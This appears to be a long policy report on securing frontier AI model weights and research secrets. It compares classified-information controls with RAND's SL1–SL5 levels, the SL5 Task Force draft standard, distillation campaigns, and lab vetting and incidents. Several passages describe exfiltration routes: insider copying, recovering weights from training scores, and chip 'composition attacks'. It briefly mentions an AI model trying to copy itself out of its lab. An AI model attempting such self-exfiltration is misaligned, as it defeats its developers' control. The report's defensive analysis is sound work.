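Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, as the main defense, dividing research into compartments that become stricter as the expected attacker becomes more capable. At the highest level, nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That would hinder research, since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The government faced a similar trade-off between security and sharing information when it gave Manning access to the State Department's cables.

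### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers, which requires neither the weight file nor an insider. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes attackers who send millions of queries through the interfaces companies provide for paying customers.

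In a 2026 joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Lawfare reported that Anthropic has said Chinese labs held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

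An output limit high enough for ordinary customers would not have stopped this. If each of the 16 million exchanges returned 1,000 tokens of about four characters, the answers would total 64 gigabytes, about 3 percent of the size of the 2-terabyte file.

Distillation produces an imitation that is usually weaker than the original. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of American models but are similar and cheaper, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The three agencies accept that distillation itself is a legitimate technique, and the American companies that complain of it compete with those they accuse. But the agencies also say it has significantly shortened the Chinese companies' development times, so a lab that guards only its weights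 may still lose part of its lead.

None of the leaks by cleared people resembles distillation, because the developers took only what the models were built to give out. Classification would prevent distillation only by keeping the model away from the public. An owner that wants to keep selling access needs to check who its customers are and watch for unusual patterns in their questions.

### Which lessons carry over

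The objection that leaked documents are the wrong evidence about weights applies well to the methods that Winner and Teixeira used. It applies much less to Snowden's case, because he copied files in bulk with an administrator's rights. It hardly applies to the failures of supervision that several of the cases share, or to the theft of research secrets.

| Lesson from the leaks | For the weight file | For research secrets |
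|---|---|---|
| Staff could open far more than their jobs required | Easier to fix, because almost nobody needs to read the file | Applies in full, and researchers often have good reasons to read widely |
| Administrators could copy what they maintained | Applies in full | Applies in full |
| People carried out paper and handwritten notes | Mostly irrelevant, but guards need to find storage devices | Applies in full, and no search can find what someone remembers |
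| Alerts missed bulk copying | Weaker, if a narrow outlet makes copying slow | Mostly irrelevant, because the secret may be a few sentences long |
| Supervisors kept their concerns to themselves | Applies in full | Applies in full |
| Owners learned of the loss months later | Applies in full, unless output limits are very strict | Probably worse, because a rival's sudden progress may look like its own work |

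The difference also affects which leak rate to use. The rate based on leak referrals includes many facts passed on in conversation, so it is a poor guide to thefts of weights but a reasonable starting point for research secrets. It is probably too low even for those, because agencies refer suspected crimes, and the experts that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted also saw a major risk in employees who give something away by accident.

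## Matching classified controls to the security levels

The table compares eight classified controls with RAND's benchmarks and with what happened in the leaks, to help identify which of RAND's measures the classified rules already cover and which a project to classify AI weights would have to add. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 must also have every measure listed for SL1 to SL3. Cross-domain transfer means moving data between networks at different classification levels.

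| Control | What the classified rules require | Lowest RAND level with something comparable | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need to know and compartments | Holders of information check that the recipient needs it; compartments admit only named people | SL1 for access by role; SL3 for caps on the number of people | Need to know failed with Manning, Winner and Teixeira; Pho and Rahman both took compartmented material |
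| Two-person control | No general rule; agencies adopt it for particular tasks | SL3 for changing sensitive code or copying the weights; SL5 for all contact with the system | Missing when Snowden moved files; only partly working at the NSA in 2016 |
| Removable-media control | No removal from official premises without authorization; limits on discs and drives vary by network | SL3 for blocking unapproved USB devices; SL4 for removing or sealing the ports | Missing for Manning; ineffective on the CIA's DevLAN |
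| SCIF construction | Directive 705's standards for walls, doors, alarms and shielding | SL5; SL4 asks only for basic protection against eavesdropping | No public case here of an outsider breaking in; staff carried material out |
| Isolated networks and cross-domain transfer | Separation from the internet; extra controls where networks of different levels meet | SL3 as one of three options; SL4 for physically separate storage; SL5 for complete isolation | No confirmed outside intrusion in these cases; insiders copied from within |
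| System accreditation | Official approval before use, though the owner may list some controls as future work | SL2, as an outside review; no level requires government approval | Manning's brigade had none; DevLAN had it and still lost the CIA's tools |
| Insider threat program | Monitoring of users, sharing of warning signs, staff training | SL3; the government's own national policy at SL4 | Unfinished for Snowden; missed DevLAN; supervisors kept reports on Teixeira from it |
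| Testing by simulated attackers | Varies by system; the main executive orders do not require it | SL2 for an outside penetration test; SL3 for a team with employee credentials | No public sign of one that exposed these weaknesses first |

### Strong walls and weak file controls

RAND expects some version of need to know, removable-media control and insider threat programs by SL3, and these controls have the worst record in the table. It does not call for SCIF construction or isolated networks, which have the best record, until SL4 or SL5. A classified facility can therefore have walls that meet SL5 and a server whose files any administrator can copy. Because the levels are cumulative, that facility is at SL2 at best. RAND warned that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another.

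Isolated networks may be breached more often than the public record shows, since a government has little reason to announce that a foreign service got in. RAND's examples of such breaches include Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz. According to news reports RAND cites, the attackers set up several front companies to get a mechanic into the plant with a USB device. Because the network was isolated, they had to find someone who could get inside, which is slower and riskier than hacking from abroad but well within the means of a state.

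RAND's version of need to know is easier to check than the government's because it sets numerical limits, and an assessor can compare any such limit with the number of accounts. Executive Order 13526 requires only that the number of people in a special access program be reasonably small. At SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on a server with limited output, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorized people falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

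Two-person control at SL3 applies more to software than to physical access. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, with no "force submit" button or other way around the rule. SL4 adds a delay of, for example, 24 hours before a change takes effect. Without the delay, an intruder who controlled two employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. The delay would also help against someone like Snowden, whose colleagues gave him their credentials, because other people would have a day to notice the change.

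The SL2 entry for accreditation is a loose match. RAND asks for an accredited outside organization to review the system and try to break into it before anyone considers it secure. DevLAN met every CIA requirement without monitoring its users, so government approval evidently did not depend on passing such a test. Even at SL5, where protection must equal that required for Top Secret/SCI, RAND says government accreditation is not necessary.

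The tests at the higher levels are much closer to what Snowden and Schulte did. An SL3 lab pays an elite outside team and gives it employee credentials and the system's design and code. An SL4 lab also runs software inside the protected area that constantly tries to copy itself out to the internet, and has people look for ways to get the weights out, starting from the server that holds them. A classified project could adopt these tests without waiting for a new rule, and would learn more from a week of them than from another review of the paperwork.

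### What classification leaves out

*Limits on output.* Rules for classified information mostly govern who may receive it and whether a particular item may leave, rather than the total amount that leaves. SL4 requires hardware limits on that total for every continuous connection between the weights and the outside world, for example by using cables that can carry only a limited amount of data.

An SL5 project can go further by keeping the weights on a network with no outside connections and requiring several people to approve anything that leaves. RAND caps outgoing data at 50 gigabytes a month, though a project would need to adjust this limit to the size of its model.

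*Interfaces that resist copying.* From SL3 onward, RAND recommends that even authorized users access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, under an output limit, or in an isolated room. Such software can leak the weights in unexpected ways. For example, if engineers can choose any formula for scoring the model during training, and the server returns the scores, they can work out the weights from those scores.

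At SL5, one option is a device modeled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without revealing it. The new device would hold the weights, run the model and allow limited further training, but could not output the weights. RAND considered this far more robust than its other suggestions because no group of insiders, however large, could access the weights, but it knew of no such device in 2024. Unsolved problems included how to move weights between devices and how to synchronize many devices while a model trains.

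*Approved code only.* SL4 devices with access to the weights may run only programs that have passed a thorough security review, unless an important business need requires an exception. RAND expected popular machine learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. A lab would then have to secure them at great expense or write its own. Manning's network also had a rule against unauthorized software, but her workstation still ran Wget, so the device itself has to block unapproved programs for the rule to work.

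*Protection inside the chips.* A lab can encrypt stored weights, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the server may then be able to read them from memory. A guarded room doesn't stop administrators from doing this, because they work inside it. Confidential computing protects the weights by running the model in a sealed area of the hardware. The key to the weights never leaves that area, which runs only code that has been checked and signed and releases only the model's answer. RAND's experts disagreed about much else, but they overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step to take, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

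SL3 also requires two independent layers of defense, SL4 four and SL5 eight. A layer counts as independent only if it would hold after all the others had failed. A classified facility's clearances, guarded door and isolated network provide no such layers against a cleared administrator, who routinely gets past all three to do the job.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

RAND's benchmarks are lists of suggestions. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together AI lab engineers, government security specialists and data center companies, made the first attempt to turn the top level, SL5, into a standard that a lab could build to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to give labs the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of putting it into effect within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology,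 the effort's parent organization, acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5, and thinks that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches it.

The draft has 43 controls, which modify entries in NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The government's baselines for classified systems use the same catalog, so a security officer who works with those systems would recognize the format. About ten of the 43 add little, since they mostly refer the reader to existing NIST guidance on supply chains. This version deliberately leaves most ordinary controls to existing standards and covers things that a lab must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips.

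*Zones for weights.* All work takes place on an SL5 network with no connection to any outside network. It can link several buildings, but each link must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The network contains the Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated zones for any system that handles the weights directly. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and programs must be tested and signed before they enter. Researchers, and AI models doing research, run their experiments outside the enclaves.

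A physical bandwidth limit caps how much data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the lab needs to send out far less data than the weights contain. To reduce the output, they suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or sending only a brief plan for a weaker model to carry out. They have not yet set a figure for the limit.

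The enclaves would hamper research. Each must fit in one building, and no network may connect two of them directly, so any transfer above the limit must go on encrypted physical media. Training one model across several sites might become impossible. The draft is meant mainly for a lab whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Such a lab would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so losing the connection to customers would matter less to it.

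The enclaves also offer much less protection for research secrets, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

For physical security, the draft borrows the parts of Directive 705 that suit the threat and adds many requirements of its own. Anything with network access to protected material must be in a "Red Zone," with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, double-door entry traps and no wireless devices. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. If protected material is left in the open, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. Ordinary SCIF rules require hardened or alarmed conduits only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires them for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone. Computers that process the weights must be in shielded racks, because a nearby receiver might otherwise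 read data from their stray electromagnetic signals. The racks must weaken those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

Directive 705 was not written for AI data centers, and Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated version. They would apply different parts of the directive depending on whether a lab is worried only about theft of its weights or also about sabotage and stolen research ideas.

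A SCIF needs government accreditation, but in the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager gives that approval instead. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with a government's approval. They are right to doubt it. The NSA declared two of its own reforms complete shortly before the numbers they were meant to reduce rose. A security officer whose employer is weeks from releasing a model would be under more pressure than the NSA, which had no product to launch.

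Replacing self-certification with government accreditation would remove that conflict of interest, but DevLAN shows that this would not be enough. Approval should require that an outside team, chosen by the government or another independent body, has tried and failed to get a dummy weight file out.

The draft SL5 standard does not yet include a detailed mapping to Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle Secret information. The full standard will build on IL6, and the mapping is planned for a later version. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, a website for browsing the controls, IL6 combines four sets of requirements: FedRAMP High, a federal standard for cloud services; CNSSI 1253; a supplement for classified information; and FedRAMP+, a further Defense Department set.

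That map would show an assessor exactly what a cloud approved for Secret data still lacks. Until it appears, a company's statement that its cloud meets IL6 is at most evidence that it meets RAND's middle levels. RAND puts controls equivalent to FedRAMP High at SL4. IL6 is also a standard for Secret information, one level below the Top Secret/SCI protection that RAND expects at SL5.

The largest gap may be in AI chips that neither a lab nor a government can buy yet. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that control on their own which memory the rest of the server can read, encrypt everything they send to one another, resist physical tampering, and reject unsigned code. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of this, and commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attack.

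Commercial chips also lack a defense against what the draft calls composition attacks, in which each operation is permitted but a particular sequence leaks the weights. One research design has the chip's built-in software check the order of operations. Engineers could also bundle the operations into larger blocks that they have checked in advance. Chip companies must design most of the other protections into the chip before manufacturing starts, so a lab that waits for an emergency will get them years too late.

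Government involvement would help in some areas. Agencies and their contractors can get encryption devices certified by the NSA to a higher standard than the draft requires, and may be able to use specially trusted chip suppliers. They can also use background checks that no private company can match, whereas the draft has to approximate clearances with five tiers of staff vetting.

The draft also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, though it has no specific measures for this yet. Clearances and nondisclosure agreements are no use against a model, but a slow cable would work as well against one as against a person.

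### Rating three kinds of classified system

"Classified" could mean a Secret network, a Top Secret/SCI network or a special access program, and these would protect weights to different degrees. Each needs one rating for the measures it has and another for the attackers it has been shown to stop.

A Secret network modeled on SIPRNet has some measures from fairly high on RAND's list, including separation from the internet and, in an IL6 cloud, controls at the level of FedRAMP High. But a Secret marking doesn't require the SL3 measures that would keep an authorized user from copying the weights. Manning took hundreds of thousands of records from SIPRNet with an ordinary account. The later block on writing to discs would stop anyone from repeating her method, but there is no public evidence that the network would stop an administrator. The network should count as SL2 until a test shows otherwise.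 It probably does better than that against outside hackers, but the public record can't show how much better.

A Top Secret/SCI network adds SCIFs and a stricter background investigation, which brings it closer to one item on the SL5 list. It would be much harder to bug or burgle. But Snowden took his files from networks of this kind, and he had the kind of access a weights project must give someone. The later leaks by Rahman and Laatsch were on paper, so they don't show whether an administrator could still copy a terabyte. This network also stays at SL2 for now.

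Of the three, only the special access program starts with a short access list, which is probably the hardest SL3 measure to add to a shared network later. Its managers can also impose stricter safeguards than the classification level requires. But the designation doesn't come with an output limit or a copy-resistant interface, and a "reasonably small" number of people could easily exceed RAND's caps. There is no good public test of how well such a program stops an insider.

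A special access program could reasonably claim SL3 if it installed everything on the SL3 list and then withstood an attack by a hired team that had an administrator's password. To claim SL4, it would need the hardware limits, the chip protections and four layers that still work if the thief is an administrator. None of the three could claim SL5 based on its classification.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

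Weights from a leading AI company are already on a classified government system. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory said Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it.

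On August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the move had happened and that Venado was running OpenAI's o3. NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile, also reported this but mentioned only "o-series" models.

Most of the table can't be filled in for Venado. The network is classified, so it is presumably separate from the internet, and everyone with an account presumably has a clearance. The announcements don't disclose the network's classification level, how many administrators can read the weight file, whether copying it takes two people, or whether anything limits the data that leaves. It is reasonable to keep these details secret, but without them nobody outside can place the system above SL2.

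Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, uses NVIDIA's Grace Hopper processors. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on graphics chips did not protect against physical attacks, citing NVIDIA's description of a chip from the same Hopper generation. If Los Alamos has turned on confidential computing, it may protect the weights from an administrator who tries to read them through software, but it probably would not stop one who opens the machine with the right equipment.

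Even perfect security at Los Alamos would have done little to prevent the theft of o3, because OpenAI had to keep other copies on commercial servers to sell access over the internet, and a thief could target whichever copy was least protected. The classified network makes most sense as a way to protect the scientists' questions, which could reveal what they are working on, and the model's answers.

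Venado is therefore good evidence that a company can give its weights to a classified facility and that scientists there can use them. It tells us almost nothing about whether classification can keep weights secret, because testing that would require putting a model in a classified facility and keeping no copy anywhere less secure.

### How capable a thief to plan for

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, makes the case for preparing for SL5. Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of the most capable AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state. If national security depended on such protection tomorrow, the United States would still be years away from having it.

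Nevo doesn't expect companies to close the gap themselves. A company suffers only part of the harm when someone compromises its model, and a foreign backdoor saved for wartime does it no harm in peacetime. Any company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will also fall behind. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

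The proposal is to develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them. Nevo says developing them would not in itself slow AI down. The government would first build small sites that run models without training them, a step beyond what Los Alamos has done. These sites could also take in a developer's model that turned out to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale data centers would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials.

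In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set a more modest goal for information security, which is to keep weights away from "rogue actors," meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They consider it easy to patch known software flaws, but hard to counter insiders, prevent ideologically motivated leaks, and do both without ruining productivity.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence against rival superpowers. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect others to sabotage the project, by anything from a covert attack on a training run to a strike on a data center. They think such sabotage is relatively easy. An intelligence service that can get into a data center to spoil a training run can probably steal from it too, so if they are right, there is little reason to expect any lab to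 keep its weights from a superpower. Some of RAND's experts were just as pessimistic about stopping an OC5 operation. Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to be able to see some of what happens in one another's data centers, to keep deterrence stable, and that would be awkward to arrange in a building designed to SL5.

RAND puts both disgruntled employees and well-funded terrorist groups in OC3, so most of what Hendrycks and colleagues want is SL3. Small states raise that target, because RAND puts many of the world's intelligence agencies in OC4, and defending against a pariah state with a competent agency would require SL4.

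There are two further reasons not to stop at SL3. First, a superpower that steals weights may pass them on or lose them, and they could then spread from group to group, as the iPhone hacking kit did in 2025. Second, states put very different amounts of effort into their attacks. The leading cyber powers run OC4 operations routinely, but RAND counts only a handful of operations as OC5. A lab that reached SL4 would force a superpower to mount one of these rare operations to steal its weights. Forcing it to do so would be very valuable even if the operation succeeded.

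The strongest argument for Nevo's position is timing. A lab can cut its access list in a month, but it can't add tamper protection to chips it has already installed. RAND generally advised labs to get one level working well before starting the next, but to start measures that take years in parallel. Both sides could accept a plan in which labs implement SL3 immediately, have an outside team test it, and then move to SL4, while chip companies and architects work on the slow parts of SL5.

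They would still disagree about whether to spend tens of billions on full-scale SL5 data centers. Testing Nevo's small sites is a fairly cheap way to find out who is right. If the NSA's attackers keep extracting the weights from a prototype after several rounds of repairs, the full-scale data centers will be very hard to justify.

Classification supplies the vetting, encryption and counterintelligence that SL5 requires and that a private company would struggle to match. A project worried mainly about ideological insiders would do better to spend its money first on making the weights difficult to copy, because Manning and Snowden got past the controls that classification supplies.

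## Staff vetting and monitoring at AI labs compared with a security clearance

AI labs already check the people they hire and monitor what they do on company systems, so requiring clearances would help only as far as a clearance improves on this. The government can find out much more than a company can about someone before they start work. After that, a lab can watch and restrict them about as much as an agency can, and better controls at that stage could have stopped most of the leakers in the earlier cases.

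### Which insiders the labs plan for

Anthropic protects its most capable models under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. The controls are mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," according to the company's policy history (Anthropic, 2026). The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. Anyone with even temporary access to systems that process the weights did not count as a basic insider, so the standard did not cover the engineers and administrators best placed to copy the weights, including a lab's equivalent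 of Snowden or Schulte.

Anthropic still put sophisticated insiders out of scope in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's 186-page document. Anthropic also excluded states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of protecting against these attackers. It listed ten notable controls on the weights but redacted caveats on six of them, without showing which.

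Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. SL4 and protection against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" appear only among the recommendations. Anthropic recommends the insider protection once AI can automate the work of large research teams. These controls would apply to everyone, including the chief executive, and would restrict how insiders use a model as well as guard against theft.

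Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moves. This is a stronger argument against pausing development than against restricting the few dozen people who can copy the model weights.

The other two leading labs had promised less when Nevo reviewed their frameworks. OpenAI had named no concrete measures, and Google DeepMind had planned only SL2, which doesn't cover insiders.

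### A rating at or just below SL3

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and that someone should require them to.

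Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, but it also relies on the Financial Times, so it is not independent support.

The objection is reasonable, since an outsider can't see whether a lab enforces its two-person rule, and RAND could have missed a strong control as easily as a weak one. But Anthropic's own statements lead to much the same conclusion. SL3 requires a lab to stop privileged users as well as ordinary staff. If Anthropic meant the same thing by "sophisticated insiders" in August 2026 as it did in 2025, it does not claim to stop the people with access to the weights, so it is not fully at SL3.

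The case for clearances depends heavily on which attackers keep the labs below SL3, and none of these accounts specifies that. Better vetting would not stop criminal hackers. It would help somewhat if the weakness is staff who can copy the weights, but making the weights hard to copy would probably help more.

### Incidents and hires in 2026

In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a breach by contractors at its data-labeling vendors, whose workers judge and annotate training material. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models.

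Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. The response was very fast, but once again the owner's monitoring did not detect the breach first.

ai.rud.is puts the number of people doing this kind of work at roughly 50,000, and only the vendors had vetted them. Clearing 50,000 people to grade a chatbot's answers would be absurd. Anthropic could instead keep them away from its strongest models, and treat a vendor's vetting much as OPM should have treated its contractor's passwords.

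The other public incident, reported in October 2026, was an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI, apparently with a bug in a meeting room. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who argued that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The case bears mainly on research secrets, because a hidden microphone can't pick up a weight file but could easily record two engineers explaining a training technique. SCIFs, the secure rooms used for classified work, are a good defense against bugging. A clearance would help only if whoever planted the device had something in their past for investigators to find.

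The labs have responded by hiring people who used to do this work for the government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes another Financial Times article, from November. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI also separates private meeting rooms from public ones, and Meta houses its top AI team in a building that other employees cannot enter.

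Former government agents who work at AI labs know how foreign intelligence services recruit, but they no longer have their legal powers. A former FBI agent at OpenAI can't search the bureau's files for information on a job applicant or get a warrant.

### The six stages of vetting

| Stage | Security clearance | Private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | A long form, government and financial records, interviews with people who know the applicant, and sometimes a polygraph | Identity, education, references, and criminal and credit records within legal limits |
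| Decision | Officials apply common written guidelines, and the applicant can appeal | The company applies its own standards |
| Continuous vetting | Automated checks against government and commercial records | Commercial checks, usually with the employee's permission |
| Foreign contacts | A duty to report them, which officials can check against travel records and intelligence | A duty to report them, if the company imposes one, with few ways to check |
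| Monitoring at work | Varies by agency and system | Broad power over the company's own systems |
| After leaving | A lasting duty of secrecy, backed by espionage law | Contracts, backed by trade secret law |

The government's largest advantage in investigating candidates is access to its own files. A private lab considering Snowden in 2012 could have checked his references and criminal record, but it would never have seen the database entry that had led the CIA to refuse him. The NSA didn't learn of the entry either, so the advantage didn't help in his case. The government may also know from its own spying that a foreign service has recruited someone, which no reference check will reveal.

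Anthropic needs this kind of help. Constantin reports that the company told investors, in the documents for its stock market listing, that people had already applied for jobs under false identities and that it expects more to do so. A careful employer can catch a crude impostor by meeting applicants in person and calling their former managers on numbers it finds independently. It would have much more trouble catching someone with a real career that a foreign intelligence service has guided for years. Cuba guided Kendall Myers in this way, and the clearance system didn't catch him either.

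The law also prevents a company from adopting the whole clearance process. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving applicants or staff polygraph tests, although the government may test some contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes. Disability law limits questions about health, so a lab can't simply copy the clearance form's questions about psychological treatment. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer needs written permission to buy a background report, and must show an applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, restricts credit checks further, but its exception for jobs with access to trade secrets would probably cover anyone who handles weights.

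Vetting would lose little without the polygraph. Snowden passed his on the second attempt, and Cuban officers had Ana Montes practice for hers.

The guidelines for clearance decisions, in effect since 2017, list thirteen areas of concern, including foreign influence, finances, drugs and past handling of protected information. Officials weigh each problem against the rest of a person's life. A lab could quickly write a similar list, but it would find the officials' independence harder to copy, because they have no product to launch and little stake in whether a talented engineer goes elsewhere.

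The government's clearance decision also follows a person from job to job. Private employers, fearing lawsuits, often confirm only a former employee's title and dates, so a lab could hire an engineer without learning that another lab had dismissed them on suspicion. The labs could agree to share more, but their lawyers would first need to examine privacy, defamation and competition law.

In continuous vetting, the government runs automated checks for events such as new arrests, serious debts and unreported travel. At the 2025 rate, a team of 50 would generate about five alerts a year, few enough for a security officer to discuss each one with the person concerned. Because the checks find only events that leave a record, they would not have detected Schulte's quarrel with a colleague in early 2016 or Manning throwing chairs.

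People with security clearances must report many of their foreign contacts and most unofficial foreign travel. A lab can ask the same of its staff, provided it asks everyone in the same job. If it questioned only employees born in China, it would risk a discrimination claim and miss anyone else whom a Chinese intelligence officer had approached. The best reason for a reporting rule is that it gives honest employees an easy way to mention a strange approach before they have anything to hide.

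A lab owns its computers and can generally log whatever employees do on them. In October 2024 Anthropic described non-binding plans for several internal clearance levels, an insider threat program that encourages staff to report risks, and temporary instead of permanent access to the weights. The plans also included decoys, such as files of fake weights that set off an alarm when anyone accesses them. Nobody's job involves copying a fake model, so decoys avoid the problem that made the NSA's traffic alerts fail.

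Some of the controls in the August 2026 report would have helped against the leakers in the earlier cases. One requires privileged cloud accounts to sign in again every hour, which would probably have ended the leftover administrator session that Schulte used to copy the CIA's archives. On this point, a private lab seems to be ahead of where the CIA was in 2016. It is unknown whether the control covers every machine that holds weights, and the NSA's repairs showed that a listed control may not work in practice.

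Anthropic's next step is an "eyes on everything" state. Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to have AI search them for worrying behavior by insiders. Such a system could read far more than a human team, including the one at the Defense Intelligence Agency where Laatsch worked. It would also flag many harmless oddities, and the supervisors at Otis show how people respond when every report gets a colleague into trouble.

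Cleared people sign an agreement that binds them for life, even after they leave their jobs, and they can go to prison for violating the Espionage Act. Stealing a company's trade secrets is also a federal crime. Peter Williams got 87 months for selling trade secrets, while Nghia Pho got 66 months for taking Top Secret files home. Williams's sentence shows that an engineer who steals unclassified weights already faces years in prison. It doesn't show that trade secret law is harsher, because the two men did different things.

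Trade secret law is much weaker against someone who remembers an idea. California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, so a researcher there can join a rival lab the day after quitting. A clearance wouldn't prevent the move either, but discussing the classified parts of the old job would be a crime, though prosecutors would have to prove it.

Employees with a grievance about safety are a separate problem. A lab's confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop them from reporting lawbreaking to regulators, and they are more likely to use an official channel if they trust it. In early 2026 Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy and gave employees a way to make informal inquiries first. These measures cost almost nothing and are aimed at people who would leak out of conscience, as Snowden says he did, so they would not stop an employee who wants money.

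### Government investigation or five private tiers

The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft standard, describes in *Personnel Screening* two methods it is developing to vet people with unescorted access to the zones that hold weights.

Under the first option, a lab would partner with the government, which would use its existing powers to investigate staff and decide whether to approve them. The Task Force thinks this gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. The difficulty is that a clearance exists to give people access to government secrets, while most weights are private property.

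Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential national security memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies. The memorandum listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of help.

The second way is a private system that a lab could introduce without the government. It sorts people into five levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how sensitive their access is. SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* presents this as a way to match vetting and monitoring to the level of insider threat. The lab would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It would also rescreen anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or is flagged by continuous monitoring. Anyone who starts before their vetting is complete would work under extra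 controls.

Thirteen months between screenings is short by government standards. Before continuous vetting, a Top Secret holder could expect a new investigation about every five years. But Snowden removed files for about ten months, the FBI arrested Teixeira less than nine months after a colleague first reported him, and Schulte took the CIA's archives within weeks of his move to another branch. Each of these periods could have fallen between two screenings at the highest level. Screenings prompted by a warning therefore matter more than regular ones, and they depend on someone passing the warning on.

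The Task Force concedes that vetting for the highest tiers is still a subject of research and that the private system would benefit greatly from information the government holds. As a compromise, the lab could submit a short list of names, and the government could reply if it knew of a problem.

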